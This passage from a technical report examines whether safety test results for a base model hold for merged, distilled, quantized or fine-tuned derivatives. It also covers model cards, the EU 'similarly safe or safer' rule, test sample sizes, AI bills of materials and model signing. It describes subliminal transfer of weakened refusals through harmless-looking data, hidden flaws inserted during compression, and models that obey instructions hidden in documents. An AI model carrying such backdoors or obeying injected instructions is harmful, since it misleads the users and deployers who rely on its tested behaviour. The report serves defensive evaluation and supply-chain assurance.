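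Merging can also damage safety when both parents have had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, compared with 29% for the original Gemma, but their grading accuracy was at most 12.9%, down from 77% and worse than guessing.

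The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training, which probably overwhelmed the subtler grading skill. Giving both copies the same amount of data didn't restore the grading, so the imbalance in data isn't the whole explanation. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may also behave unsafely in ways that neither parent did. Test results for the parents are therefore not enough to show that the merged model is safe.

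### Distillation

An October 2026 experiment by Shang and colleagues shows how a safety test can miss differences between models that appear later. They compared five models with 1.7 billion parameters each, three of them students of other models. One teacher had received ordinary safety training after pretraining, and the other was "safety-pretrained", meaning that its developers had worked safety into the pretraining text. All five models then received the same safety training. The researchers measured how often each model gave harmful responses, averaged over four tests, and then fine-tuned each for one pass on school maths problems.

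| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, not distilled | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student of a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Student that copied a safety-pretrained teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student that a safety-pretrained teacher corrected | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Safety-pretrained, not distilled | 0.16% | 0.80% |

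Before the maths training, all five would have looked safe to a tester. Afterwards, two of the students were slightly worse than the ordinary, undistilled model. If Company D tests its phone model and finds few harmful answers, it has good evidence about the file it tested, but little evidence about how that file will behave after a customer fine-tunes it.

The best student wrote its own answers during distillation, and the teacher corrected its prediction of each next token. This taught the student how to continue after its own mistakes. A student that copies finished answers sees only text the teacher would write, which may not include those mistakes. The method also helped larger Llama students, but less. After maths training, an 8-billion-parameter student gave harmful responses 11.86% of the time, compared with 16.66% for the same model with ordinary safety training. Only one safety-pretrained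 teacher was available for these tests.

Distillation can also weaken refusals immediately, as *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports for students that learned only harmless tasks. The prompt template, which is the fixed text around each training example, weakened refusals further. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe even after training on a teacher's safe refusals. The paper suggests that they copied the refusals without the reasoning behind them and forgot some of their earlier safety training. In *SafeSteer* (2026), however, the teacher refused nearly every request, including harmless ones, and the student learned its safety behaviour without the excessive refusals.

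### Traits hidden in harmless data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When they trained a student on those answers, it acquired the trait too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

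König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured whether unsafe behaviour passes on in the same way. They weakened the refusals of two teachers to varying degrees and collected their answers to harmless requests. Some students learned from these answers, and control students learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same requests. The transfer ratio is

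τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model fulfils. A ratio of 0 means that none of the loss passed to the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The most heavily weakened Qwen2.5 teacher fulfilled 92% of the requests, up from 4%. Its student fulfilled 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so τ = 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2, the highest reliable ratio was 0.32.

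Milder damage to the Llama teacher hardly passed to its student, which fulfilled only 5% of the requests when the teacher fulfilled 45%. A Qwen teacher that fulfilled 59% produced a student that fulfilled 25%. König and colleagues didn't check whether an unrelated disturbance to the teacher would have had the same effect, so part of the transfer may not be specific to refusals.

Inspecting the data is a weak defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing and that filtering by meaning may not be enough. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training is more promising, and can reveal the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that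 the student learns a steering vector, a consistent shift in its internal activity.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as apparently brittle, though some researchers have achieved transfer between different models by using a broad range of requests. If D's phone model comes from a different family than M, there is little evidence that it would absorb hidden traits. B faces a greater risk if it uses someone else's altered copy of M to write training examples for its own copy.

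### What a modifier can presume

The table separates the properties that tend to survive from those that don't. Nearly all of the evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and automatic judges scored most of the answers.

| Property | Usual result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Persists | Moderate for merging, limited for other changes |
| General abilities | Mostly persist | Fairly strong for mild changes, though some training runs fail badly |
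| Base model's weaknesses | Persist | Moderate, mostly from merging |
| Refusals | Often weaken, sometimes strengthen | Strong that they change, weak on how much a given change will matter |
| Calibrated caution | Weakens | Limited, from a few small and mid-sized models |
| A teacher's hidden traits | Can pass to the student | Moderate for a shared base model, weak otherwise |

Merging can weaken a model's restraint while leaving its hazardous knowledge almost intact. In the clearest example, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-tuned models back towards their base versions. Safety scores on a toxicity test fell, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that developers have tried to remove. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths after such a removal,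 and its score on hazardous biology rose from 28% to 36%. The score barely changed for a model whose developers had filtered the topic out of its pretraining data.

A merged model can inherit weaknesses from its base model even when it looks safe. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B merged with a maths model complied with 2% of plainly worded harmful requests, the lowest rate among six models. It complied with 60% when the requests used known attack templates. The original Gemma had complied with 64% of those, so the weakness came from the base model. A test that used only plainly worded requests would have missed it.

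Calibrated caution means responding in proportion to the risk or uncertainty. Losing the ability to grade harm is one way a model can lose this caution. Taraghi and colleagues found another when they tested models on questions about social groups where the only correct response was that the text didn't give the answer. Fine-tuned models got significantly more of these questions wrong. This matters to B because a pharmacy assistant often needs to say that it doesn't have enough information to recommend a dose.

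B should also be careful with A's claims that M lacks a dangerous ability. Rounding the weights is unlikely to add one, but fine-tuning on new material can, so B has to consider whether its own data might have given the model that ability.

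## When a derivative's documentation may reuse the base model's evaluations

Before Company B publishes its tuned model, it has to decide whether to copy A's test results into its own documentation, link to them, repeat the tests or leave the results out. Such results usually belong in the model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. A system card also covers the filters and other software around the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* is called a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the gpt-oss models into many different systems.

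### How often model cards mention safety

Most derivatives on Hugging Face have model cards that don't cover safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* collected derivatives of several base models, picked out cards by keyword and had a language model judge whether each card documented any safety aims or measures. Such documentation appeared for only 147 of 2,688 derivatives of four small models (5.5%), 324 of 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B (9.7%) and 12 of 132 derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B (9.1%). In some of these cards, the maker states that it deliberately removed the model's refusals.

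A safety note also doesn't reliably predict test results. The maker of one small Llama derivative trained it on a content-safety dataset and wrote a safety note, but the model scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned Llama. Another derivative had no note and scored 6 points higher. The first derivative's weights differ from the instruction-tuned model's by as much as the untuned Llama's do, so its maker probably started from the untuned version. If a model card names only the model family, readers could look up results for the wrong parent model.

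Popular models seem to do better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, report safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models. However, they searched for keywords, and their list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that merely praises a model's capabilities could match. *Learning From the Best* (2026) gives more convincing evidence because researchers read 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for only 9.76% of about 98,000 models of all kinds.

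Many model developers copy their risk sections or leave them practically empty. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), about 64,000 of 450,000 model cards had a risk section in July 2024. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that 54,448 of these sections, or 85%, contained no substantive information about risk. Removing duplicates reduced the other 9,668 to 2,672. In a 2022 snapshot, 8% of 4,546 risk sections lacked substantive information. The number of sections had grown fourteenfold by July 2024, probably in large part because people filled in templates. The counts don't distinguish text copied from a base model's card from text copied from a template.

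### What three derivative cards do with the base model's results

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that OpenAI fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content under a user-supplied policy. OpenAI advises against using them as chatbots, but anyone can download them and use them that way. It therefore repeated its tests of refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), conflicting instructions, factual errors and bias, and reported the results alongside those of the original models.

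In conversations about self-harm intentions, the share of unsafe answers from the 120b model rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. This is a larger change than OpenAI suggests when it describes the refusal results as generally on par, with minor degradations in some categories. When a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, the model kept a forbidden phrase out of its answers 78.9% of the time, down from 90.9%. The smaller model improved in some categories, such as sexual content involving minors, where its share of safe answers rose from 86.6% to 96.7%. OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations each category contains, so a reader can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

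OpenAI didn't repeat its worst-case tests for biological and cyber risks, in which it had deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes. It reasoned that the earlier work "cross applies" because the new models had no additional training data from either field. Reusing the results is sensible, since an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway. But the claim depends on OpenAI's knowledge of its own training data, and a short benchmark in each field would have made it stronger.

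*MAI-DS-R1* is the model card for a derivative of DeepSeek-R1 made by an outside company, Microsoft. Microsoft trained R1 further on 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 multilingual ones, mainly so that the model would answer questions on topics R1 had blocked. It compared the derivative with R1 and with R1-1776, another company's derivative of R1, on 320 queries designed to elicit harmful content, and reports that its model did best. Microsoft also warns that R1's limitations remain, including "security considerations", but the card does not identify most of them.

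People who quantize or republish a model may add no tests. The card for *MAI-DS-R1-GGUF*, a quantized version, puts an advertisement for the quantization method before Microsoft's description of the model. The card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* in scikit-plots' third-party repository has OpenAI's description. Copying the documentation is fine when the weights are identical, which a checksum can confirm. Copied test results would be misleading for a quantized file because they describe a model with different weights.

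Chae and colleagues propose a template under which the maker of a derivative may refer to the base model's safety card but not copy it verbatim, and must mark which sections remain valid. Significant changes require a new safety evaluation. However, the template recommends only spot checks as a minimum after fine-tuning and makes numerical benchmarks optional. A few spot checks would reveal that a model has stopped refusing altogether, but would easily miss an increase in harmful answers from 2% to 4%.

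### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a more exact rule for reusing safety evidence. Companies can sign the code to help demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model for one systemic risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

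A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company relying on the model has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

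The new model must then compare well with it:

- After identifying the risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

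The company also has to allow a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Most significantly, the company doesn't need independent external evaluators to test the new model for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time when people are already using the new model.

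A company other than the original developer can use the rule. It automatically has sufficient visibility under the Code if it has all the information, including the weights, that it would need to do the full assessment of the reference model itself. Open weights alone don't meet this standard because they don't reveal details such as what training data A used or which attacks nearly succeeded in A's tests. A modifier with less information could still argue that it knows enough, but it would need a wider safety margin. If A released M after July 2025 and never sent the AI Office a report, M can't be a reference model for anyone. B probably does too little training to count as a provider of such a model under EU guidance, so for B the rule is mostly a useful example.

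The rule seems to suit a family of models better than a fine-tuned derivative. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of training Anthropic's large, medium and small Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) together. A developer that could show Opus was safe could use the rule for Sonnet if it applied similar safeguards. The comparison makes sense because the smaller model would normally score lower on capability benchmarks.

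The condition on known differences should apply to a fine-tuned model that has kept its capability scores but no longer refuses many of the requests the base model refused. But a company that never tests refusals won't know about the difference. The AI Office could reply that the company should have foreseen it.

### Keeping part of a safety case after retraining

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for safety cases. The team, at the University of York, had already developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the testing and the deployment. Under current practice, retraining the component would mean repeating all six. The paper proposes transfer assurance,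 which would repeat only the stages that the change affects.

The work starts before any retraining. Engineers go through the original safety case, list the assumptions it depends on, and build monitors for them. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. For B's assistant, a monitor could track the share of questions about children's doses and raise an alarm if it exceeded the share in the test questions.

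When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects and write a change impact report. Sometimes they can restrict how the system is used instead of changing the model. If they retrain the model, they choose a method that limits how much of the safety case they have to redo. This idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze most layers of a neural network and train only the rest. For example, if they add a new object type to an image classifier, they have to justify the new data and labels, but they may be able to keep the evidence about the old data and the frozen layers. Finally, they update the safety case and the monitors.

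Picardi and colleagues don't test the method, and they acknowledge having no strategy yet for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally. This is the hardest part for language models, because an adapter can change how often a model refuses without changing any of the original weights. The York method also assumes that the people retraining the model have the complete safety case, but B doesn't.

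### Five questions for each claim

B can make the decision separately for each of A's claims by asking five questions:

1. Does B need the same property that A tested? A test of whether M refuses to explain how to make a poison reveals nothing about whether B's model recommends the right dose.
2. Are the weights the same, or did the change stay within limits that A tested? For a changed file, A must have tested that exact version or a range of changes that clearly includes it.
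3. Do the same safeguards run? OpenAI warns that companies using gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products, so results from a hosted service may not apply to a download.
4. Will users send the same range of requests, in similar proportions and languages, and with the same tools?
5. Is the evidence recent enough, counting from the date of A's test?

If every answer is yes, B can cite A's result with a link, the model version and the test date. If B needs evidence about a different property, A's test won't provide it and B needs another one. In the remaining cases, B can often repeat A's test on its own model.

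Unlike favourable results, known weaknesses should be presumed to carry over to the derivative. If A found that M obeys some instructions hidden in documents, B should assume that its derivative does too until a test shows otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, B takes some unnecessary precautions, which is less serious than the harm customers can suffer when B wrongly reuses a favourable result.

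The table applies the questions to five claims, assuming that A tested M in September 2026 and that all the results are still recent.

| A's claim about M | B's fine-tuned model | C's merged model | D's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removed texts on chemical weapons from the training data | Reuse, and describe B's own data | Reuse for M's share only | Don't reuse |
| M can't give significant help with biological weapons | Reuse if B's data is unrelated and a short benchmark shows no gain | Test again | Confirm with a short benchmark |
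| M answers 2% of a set of harmful requests | Test again | Test again | Test again |
| A's filter catches overdose instructions in M's English answers | Keep the filter and test it on B's answers | Drop the claim | Drop the claim |
| M sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents | Presume it persists | Presume it persists | Presume it until tested |

Company D can't reuse the claim about training data because its small model may have learned from texts that A never saw. D's model is probably less capable than M, so a short benchmark should be enough to support the claim about biological weapons. Hobbyist C knows little about how the storytelling model was trained, so C can't say whether the merged model gained a dangerous ability from that model. Neither C nor D can reuse the filter claim because neither runs the filter.

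B's medical data may well include material on toxins or infectious diseases. If so, B can't call the data unrelated to biological weapons, and would need to test its model properly for that risk.

### The size of a confirming test

Suppose B wants to show that fine-tuning hasn't made M much worse at refusing harmful requests. No test can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal, so B has to choose an increase that it would tolerate. The approximate number of prompts needed for each model is

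n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates of M and B's model, and d is the tolerated increase. The value z₁ sets the risk of passing a model that is worse by exactly d, and z₂ sets the chance that a model with no increase will pass. If both true rates are 2%, B tolerates an increase of one percentage point, and it wants a one-sided error of 5% and a power of 80%, then

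n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,425

B therefore needs about 2,425 independent prompts for each model. Its model passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on the difference between the two failure rates is below one percentage point. If M fails on 48 prompts, B's model can fail on up to 55 and still pass. Even if B's model is exactly as safe as M, it has a one in five chance of failing the test. If its true failure rate is 2.5%, which is within the tolerated increase, it will pass only about a third of the time.

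The number of prompts needed depends heavily on B's choices. A half-point tolerance requires about 9,700 prompts per model, and a two-point tolerance about 610. At a true failure rate of 20%, which is closer to some of OpenAI's harder categories, a one-point tolerance requires about 19,800. With 320 prompts per model, as in Microsoft's test, and failure rates of 2%, B could rule out only increases of about 2.75 points or more with the same power. Microsoft wanted to show an improvement, and a large improvement takes fewer prompts to demonstrate.

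B can sometimes use fewer prompts. If it sends the same prompts to both models and their results differ on only 2% of them, about 1,240 prompts are enough. If A has set a fixed limit of 3% in a contract, B can test its own model against that limit with about 1,600 prompts and doesn't need to test M.

Judging the answers takes more work than running the models. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each of the 4,850 answers in the full comparison would need about 81 hours. Automatic judges are much faster but often disagree. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, three language models gave the same verdict on only about 22% of answers. Relying on just one of them could erase or reverse the measured benefit of a safety patch. B should therefore have people check a sample of the verdicts, and use the same judges for both models.

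A pass applies only to requests like those in the test. Thousands of prompts made from fifty templates aren't independent, so they contain much less information than the formula assumes. The test also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adjusting a request until it works, or harms so rare that 2,425 prompts will probably miss them. If B retrains on the same data with a new random seed, it needs to test the new model, because Fraser and colleagues found variation between seeds. The test only compares B's model with M, so a pass doesn't show that B's model is acceptable unless M was.

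Small tolerated increases can also add up. If five makers in a chain each compare their model with its immediate parent and allow one extra percentage point of failures, the last model could fail 7% of the time even though M fails 2%. C should therefore compare its merged model with M as well as with B's model.

### Whether retesting would stop small modifiers from publishing

A serious objection is that hobbyists and small companies can't afford all this, so they would stop sharing their models. Chae and colleagues consider a version of it. Research they cite on nutrition labels and privacy notices found that mandatory disclosure can be expensive, crowd out more useful information and favour large firms. They reply that model documentation is for technically capable people, so it should be less burdensome and more effective than those disclosures. That may be true of Company B, but it doesn't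 help Hobbyist C, who may be good at merging models and know nothing about statistics.

The objection holds against a rule requiring every modifier to repeat every test. The growth in empty risk sections suggests that many people would respond to such a rule by writing filler. The claim-by-claim approach requires less, because B can reuse some of A's results and test only the claims it wants to make. C can publish the merged model with the sentence "I haven't tested this model for safety", which takes almost no effort to write and is more useful than a copied table of M's results. Anyone who then builds C's model into a product has to do the testing, and is more likely than C to have the money and to know what the product is for.

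How much testing a derivative needs can also depend on what is at stake. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ties the amount of scrutiny to the risk, lets companies avoid repeating assessments that are still appropriate, and allows smaller firms to write less detailed reports. A storytelling model for a few friends needs much less evidence than a pharmacy assistant. Some hobby projects would still face the real but fair disadvantage of attracting fewer users if their model cards stated that nobody had tested them.

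An upstream developer such as A could save B much of this work by publishing its test prompts, its instructions for judges and M's result on every prompt. B would then have to run and grade only its own model. Public test sets already help. The five safety sets in the *Safety Direction Adapter* study contain 4,239 prompts in total, although many may be too similar to count as independent. Modifiers could train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident, so A could keep some prompts private and run them on derivatives for a small fee. If A signed the results and tied them to the exact file it tested, C and other later users could rely on them as well.

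## Bills of materials and signed attestations for AI models

If A runs its private prompts on B's tuned model and signs the result, hospital E still has to confirm that the result is for the file it installed. If A tested only M, E also needs to know how B's file relates to M. An AI bill of materials helps by listing the models, data, software and suppliers that make up a system. An attestation is a signed statement that binds a claim, such as a test result, to an identified file. Both identify a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one byte changes.

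### What an AI bill of materials records

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, grouped into seven clusters. The elements are voluntary and create no standard or legal requirement, although some countries may require part of the same information by law.

| Cluster | What it covers | Possible entry for B's assistant |
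|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The bill itself: author, signature, date, tools | Company B, December 2026 |
| System-level properties | Components, data flows, intended use | Tuned model, filter, medicines database |
| Models | Identity, origin, training and licence of each model | Hash of the tuned weights, fine-tuned from M |
| Dataset properties | Content, provenance, sensitivity, licence | Questions about medicines, no patient records |
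| Infrastructure | Software and hardware that the system needs | Version of the software that runs the model |
| Security properties | Safeguards, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Output filter, access controls |
| Key performance indicators | Security metrics and operating figures | Resistance to manipulation, response time |

E can use the model's hash to check that the bill describes the file E has. The producer element can name several companies, so it can list A for the pretraining and B for the fine-tuning. The licence element also specifies whether the weights, architecture, data or training are open.

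The signature of a bill of materials' author covers the bill, not the model. The author may be an outside company that never saw the training, so E should check whether the author also produced the model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could forge the list of components if it is unsigned.

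A model's lineage covers the models that its producer fine-tuned or distilled to make it, as well as its known derivatives. The G7 guidance includes lineage in the model's description, along with capabilities and known limitations, rather than in a separate element. B could therefore write "based on M" without specifying the version. It would be better for B to give M a separate entry with its own hash. The guidance also has no element for refusal rates or tests of dangerous capabilities. The closest are known limitations and security metrics, so B would have to link to A's safety case as an external reference.

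### The general SBOM and its two formats

An AI system is also software, so the G7 elements add to the general ones in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July with 17 partner organisations. The update added hashes, licences and signatures for all software, but nothing specific to AI. It also asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. This is useful for models because A may not want to disclose what it trained M on, while B doesn't know.

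The two documents define a dependency differently. CISA defines it as a component that another component needs in order to operate. B's product needs M's weights if B made an adapter, but not if B fine-tuned the whole model and saved a new file. On a strict reading, B could leave M out of its bill of materials in the second case, although CISA advises recording copied code as a dependency. The G7 definition avoids this problem because it also covers a component that is "largely derived" from another.

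Companies mostly exchange software bills of materials (SBOMs) in two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. They often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX to AI. The volunteers considered 103 candidate fields and added 36 for models and datasets to SPDX 3.0, released in 2024. They kept the number of required fields small so that real projects would fill them in.

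Neither format covers everything a security check of a language model needs. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (October 2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues compared both formats with the fields in their own AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework. The table shows some of their results.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Yes | No |
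| Hash of every file | No | Yes |
| Signatures for the release | No | No |
| Quantization | No | No |
| Adapters | No | No |
| Rules for loading files safely | No | No |
| Results of tests for backdoors | No | No |
| Benchmark results | Yes | No |

Other researchers might disagree with some of these judgements about whether a matching field exists. For example, *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) notes that SPDX can hold checksums for files. The lack of fields for quantization and adapters is the most serious gap for inheritance, since those fields would record how someone changed a model. B can still describe its adapter in free text, but a program that searches thousands of bills for a particular adapter would probably miss it.

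Nathanson and colleagues designed AIRS after trying to complete a longer, detailed bill of materials for Meta's Llama 3.3. Many of the questions required information that Meta hadn't published or that nobody could verify. They concluded that a bill should concentrate on things someone can check, and they automated some of the checks. In a demonstration, their scanner blocked a file in an unsafe format and a weights file in which they had changed a single byte.

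Much of the information needed for a good bill of materials is missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* used an automatic generator to produce bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. All the bills had the required fields, which mainly identify the document itself, but only 73% gave a licence and 39% named any datasets. The average score for model-card information was 19.5%. Because the study generated the bills itself, these figures measure how much information is available, not how many model makers publish a bill.

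### Signing a model and checking the signature

The Open Source Security Foundation has a signature format for models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the process has four steps:

1. A's software computes the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
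2. A's training system proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It then signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files.
3. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletions. A uploads the signature alongside the model.
4. Before loading the model, B's software confirms that the signature is valid and belongs to A. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

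A can also monitor the log for signatures that someone else made in A's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify a signature after the certificate expires, because the log proves that A signed while the certificate was valid. A model hub can check signatures and display the results, but its users then have to trust the hub.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue in this format since March 2025. Checking has lagged behind signing, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models on their servers still have to set up signature checks by hand when they download a model. Red Hat ships a tool that adds the check to jobs an administrator has labelled.

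A signed statement can contain more than hashes. In-toto, a framework for attestations about steps in a software supply chain, divides a statement into a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. The software *model-signing 1.1.1* uses the same layout, and its developers want to add model-card information to the predicate later. The predicate could also contain a test result.

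### What A and B can each attest

Suppose M's weights have the hash H. A signs a statement that the model with hash H passed test T on 1 September 2026. B downloads M, confirms the hash and the signature, and fine-tunes the model on questions about medicines. B's new weights have the hash K. A's statement is still true, but it doesn't describe B's model, and E's software will find that K doesn't match H.

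| Statement | Can B truthfully sign it? |
|---|---|
| B published the model with hash K | Yes |
| B made K by fine-tuning the model with hash H | Yes |
| B used the training data with hash J | Yes |
| B verified A's signed statement about H and T | Yes, with a link to the statement |
| The model with hash K passed T | Only if B has run T on it |
| A tested the model with hash K | No |

E can now work backwards from its own copy. It computes the hash K, finds B's bill of materials under K, reads that the parent has the hash H, and looks up A's statement about H. E can then see that T was a test of M, an ancestor of its model. The signatures don't show what fine-tuning did, so whether the result can support a claim about B's model depends on the rules for reusing test results.

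An automatic check would miss an adapter, because M's original weights still have the hash H and A's signature on them is still valid. B therefore needs to sign the combination, listing the hashes of the weights, the adapter and any fixed prompt.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls A's signing identity made this statement about this file, and that nobody has altered either since. It doesn't prove that T was a good test or that M is safe, let alone that the hospital's whole system is. If T consisted of twenty clumsily worded requests and M refused them all, A could sign a truthful statement of that result, and the statement would pass every check.

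*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a rule to stop people from reading too much into signed evidence. Each source of evidence gets a list of the properties it can establish. An attestation about how someone built a file can establish the file's origin, but a bill of materials can't establish that a product meets a requirement just by listing its components. Evidence must also refer to the exact hash in question, and a pass doesn't count if another test of the same claim failed. If a developer ran a test three times on the same file and it failed once, the developer couldn't submit only the two passes. This still depends on the developer disclosing the failure, and Koch presents the scheme as a design not yet shown to work in production.

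### Checking that a derivative came from its parent

Only B vouches for its claim that it made K from H. An outsider could test the claim by repeating B's work and comparing the hashes. This should be easiest for quantization, which in its simplest form needs no new training data.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. Two had no model file. None of the other 198 recorded enough for someone to repeat the compression and know in advance that the result should match exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for details of the software build. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

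They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories and could reproduce one using only what the model cards disclosed. They reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors after adding two missing details. One was the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. The other was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. Tiny rounding differences can change which scale the software picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Fixing the setting made the outputs of two types of processor identical in most tests, with no measurable loss of quality.

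This matters because the person who compresses a model is usually not the person who trained it. Someone dishonest could insert a hidden flaw during compression and validly sign the result. Anyone who repeated the compression would get a different hash, which would reveal the tampering, provided that honest compression always produces the same hash. But Liu and Tsai point out that repeating the compression can't expose a parent model designed to misbehave once compressed. A matching hash also doesn't show that the compressed model refuses as often as the original.

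Repeating B's fine-tuning would be much harder, because an outsider would need B's data, random seed and probably the same hardware. *AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids the need to repeat training by running it on a controlled platform, which hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a bill of materials with an in-toto attestation. Users can't run their own code, because they could then falsify the record. The prototype offers only pre-approved workflows for classification and regression, so B couldn't yet use it to fine-tune a language model.

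### Linking trust statements along a chain

TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) extends signed records to the whole production process. Each dataset, piece of training code, set of weights and configuration has its own record with a signed hash. The record for the weights links to the data and code that produced them, and the record for the finished system links to the weights. In the pharmacy example, M's weights could be recorded as an input to B's training, alongside B's data.

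Safronov and colleagues describe this as propagating integrity statements. If a researcher discovers that someone poisoned one of A's datasets, A can follow the links forward to M, and B can follow them to the assistant. They can trace a security flaw in the training software the same way. These statements can be passed downstream because each concerns a fixed item. If nobody had altered a dataset when A used it, the record of that remains true whatever B does later. A test result, by contrast, stays attached to H, and a TAIBOM record for K can only refer to it.

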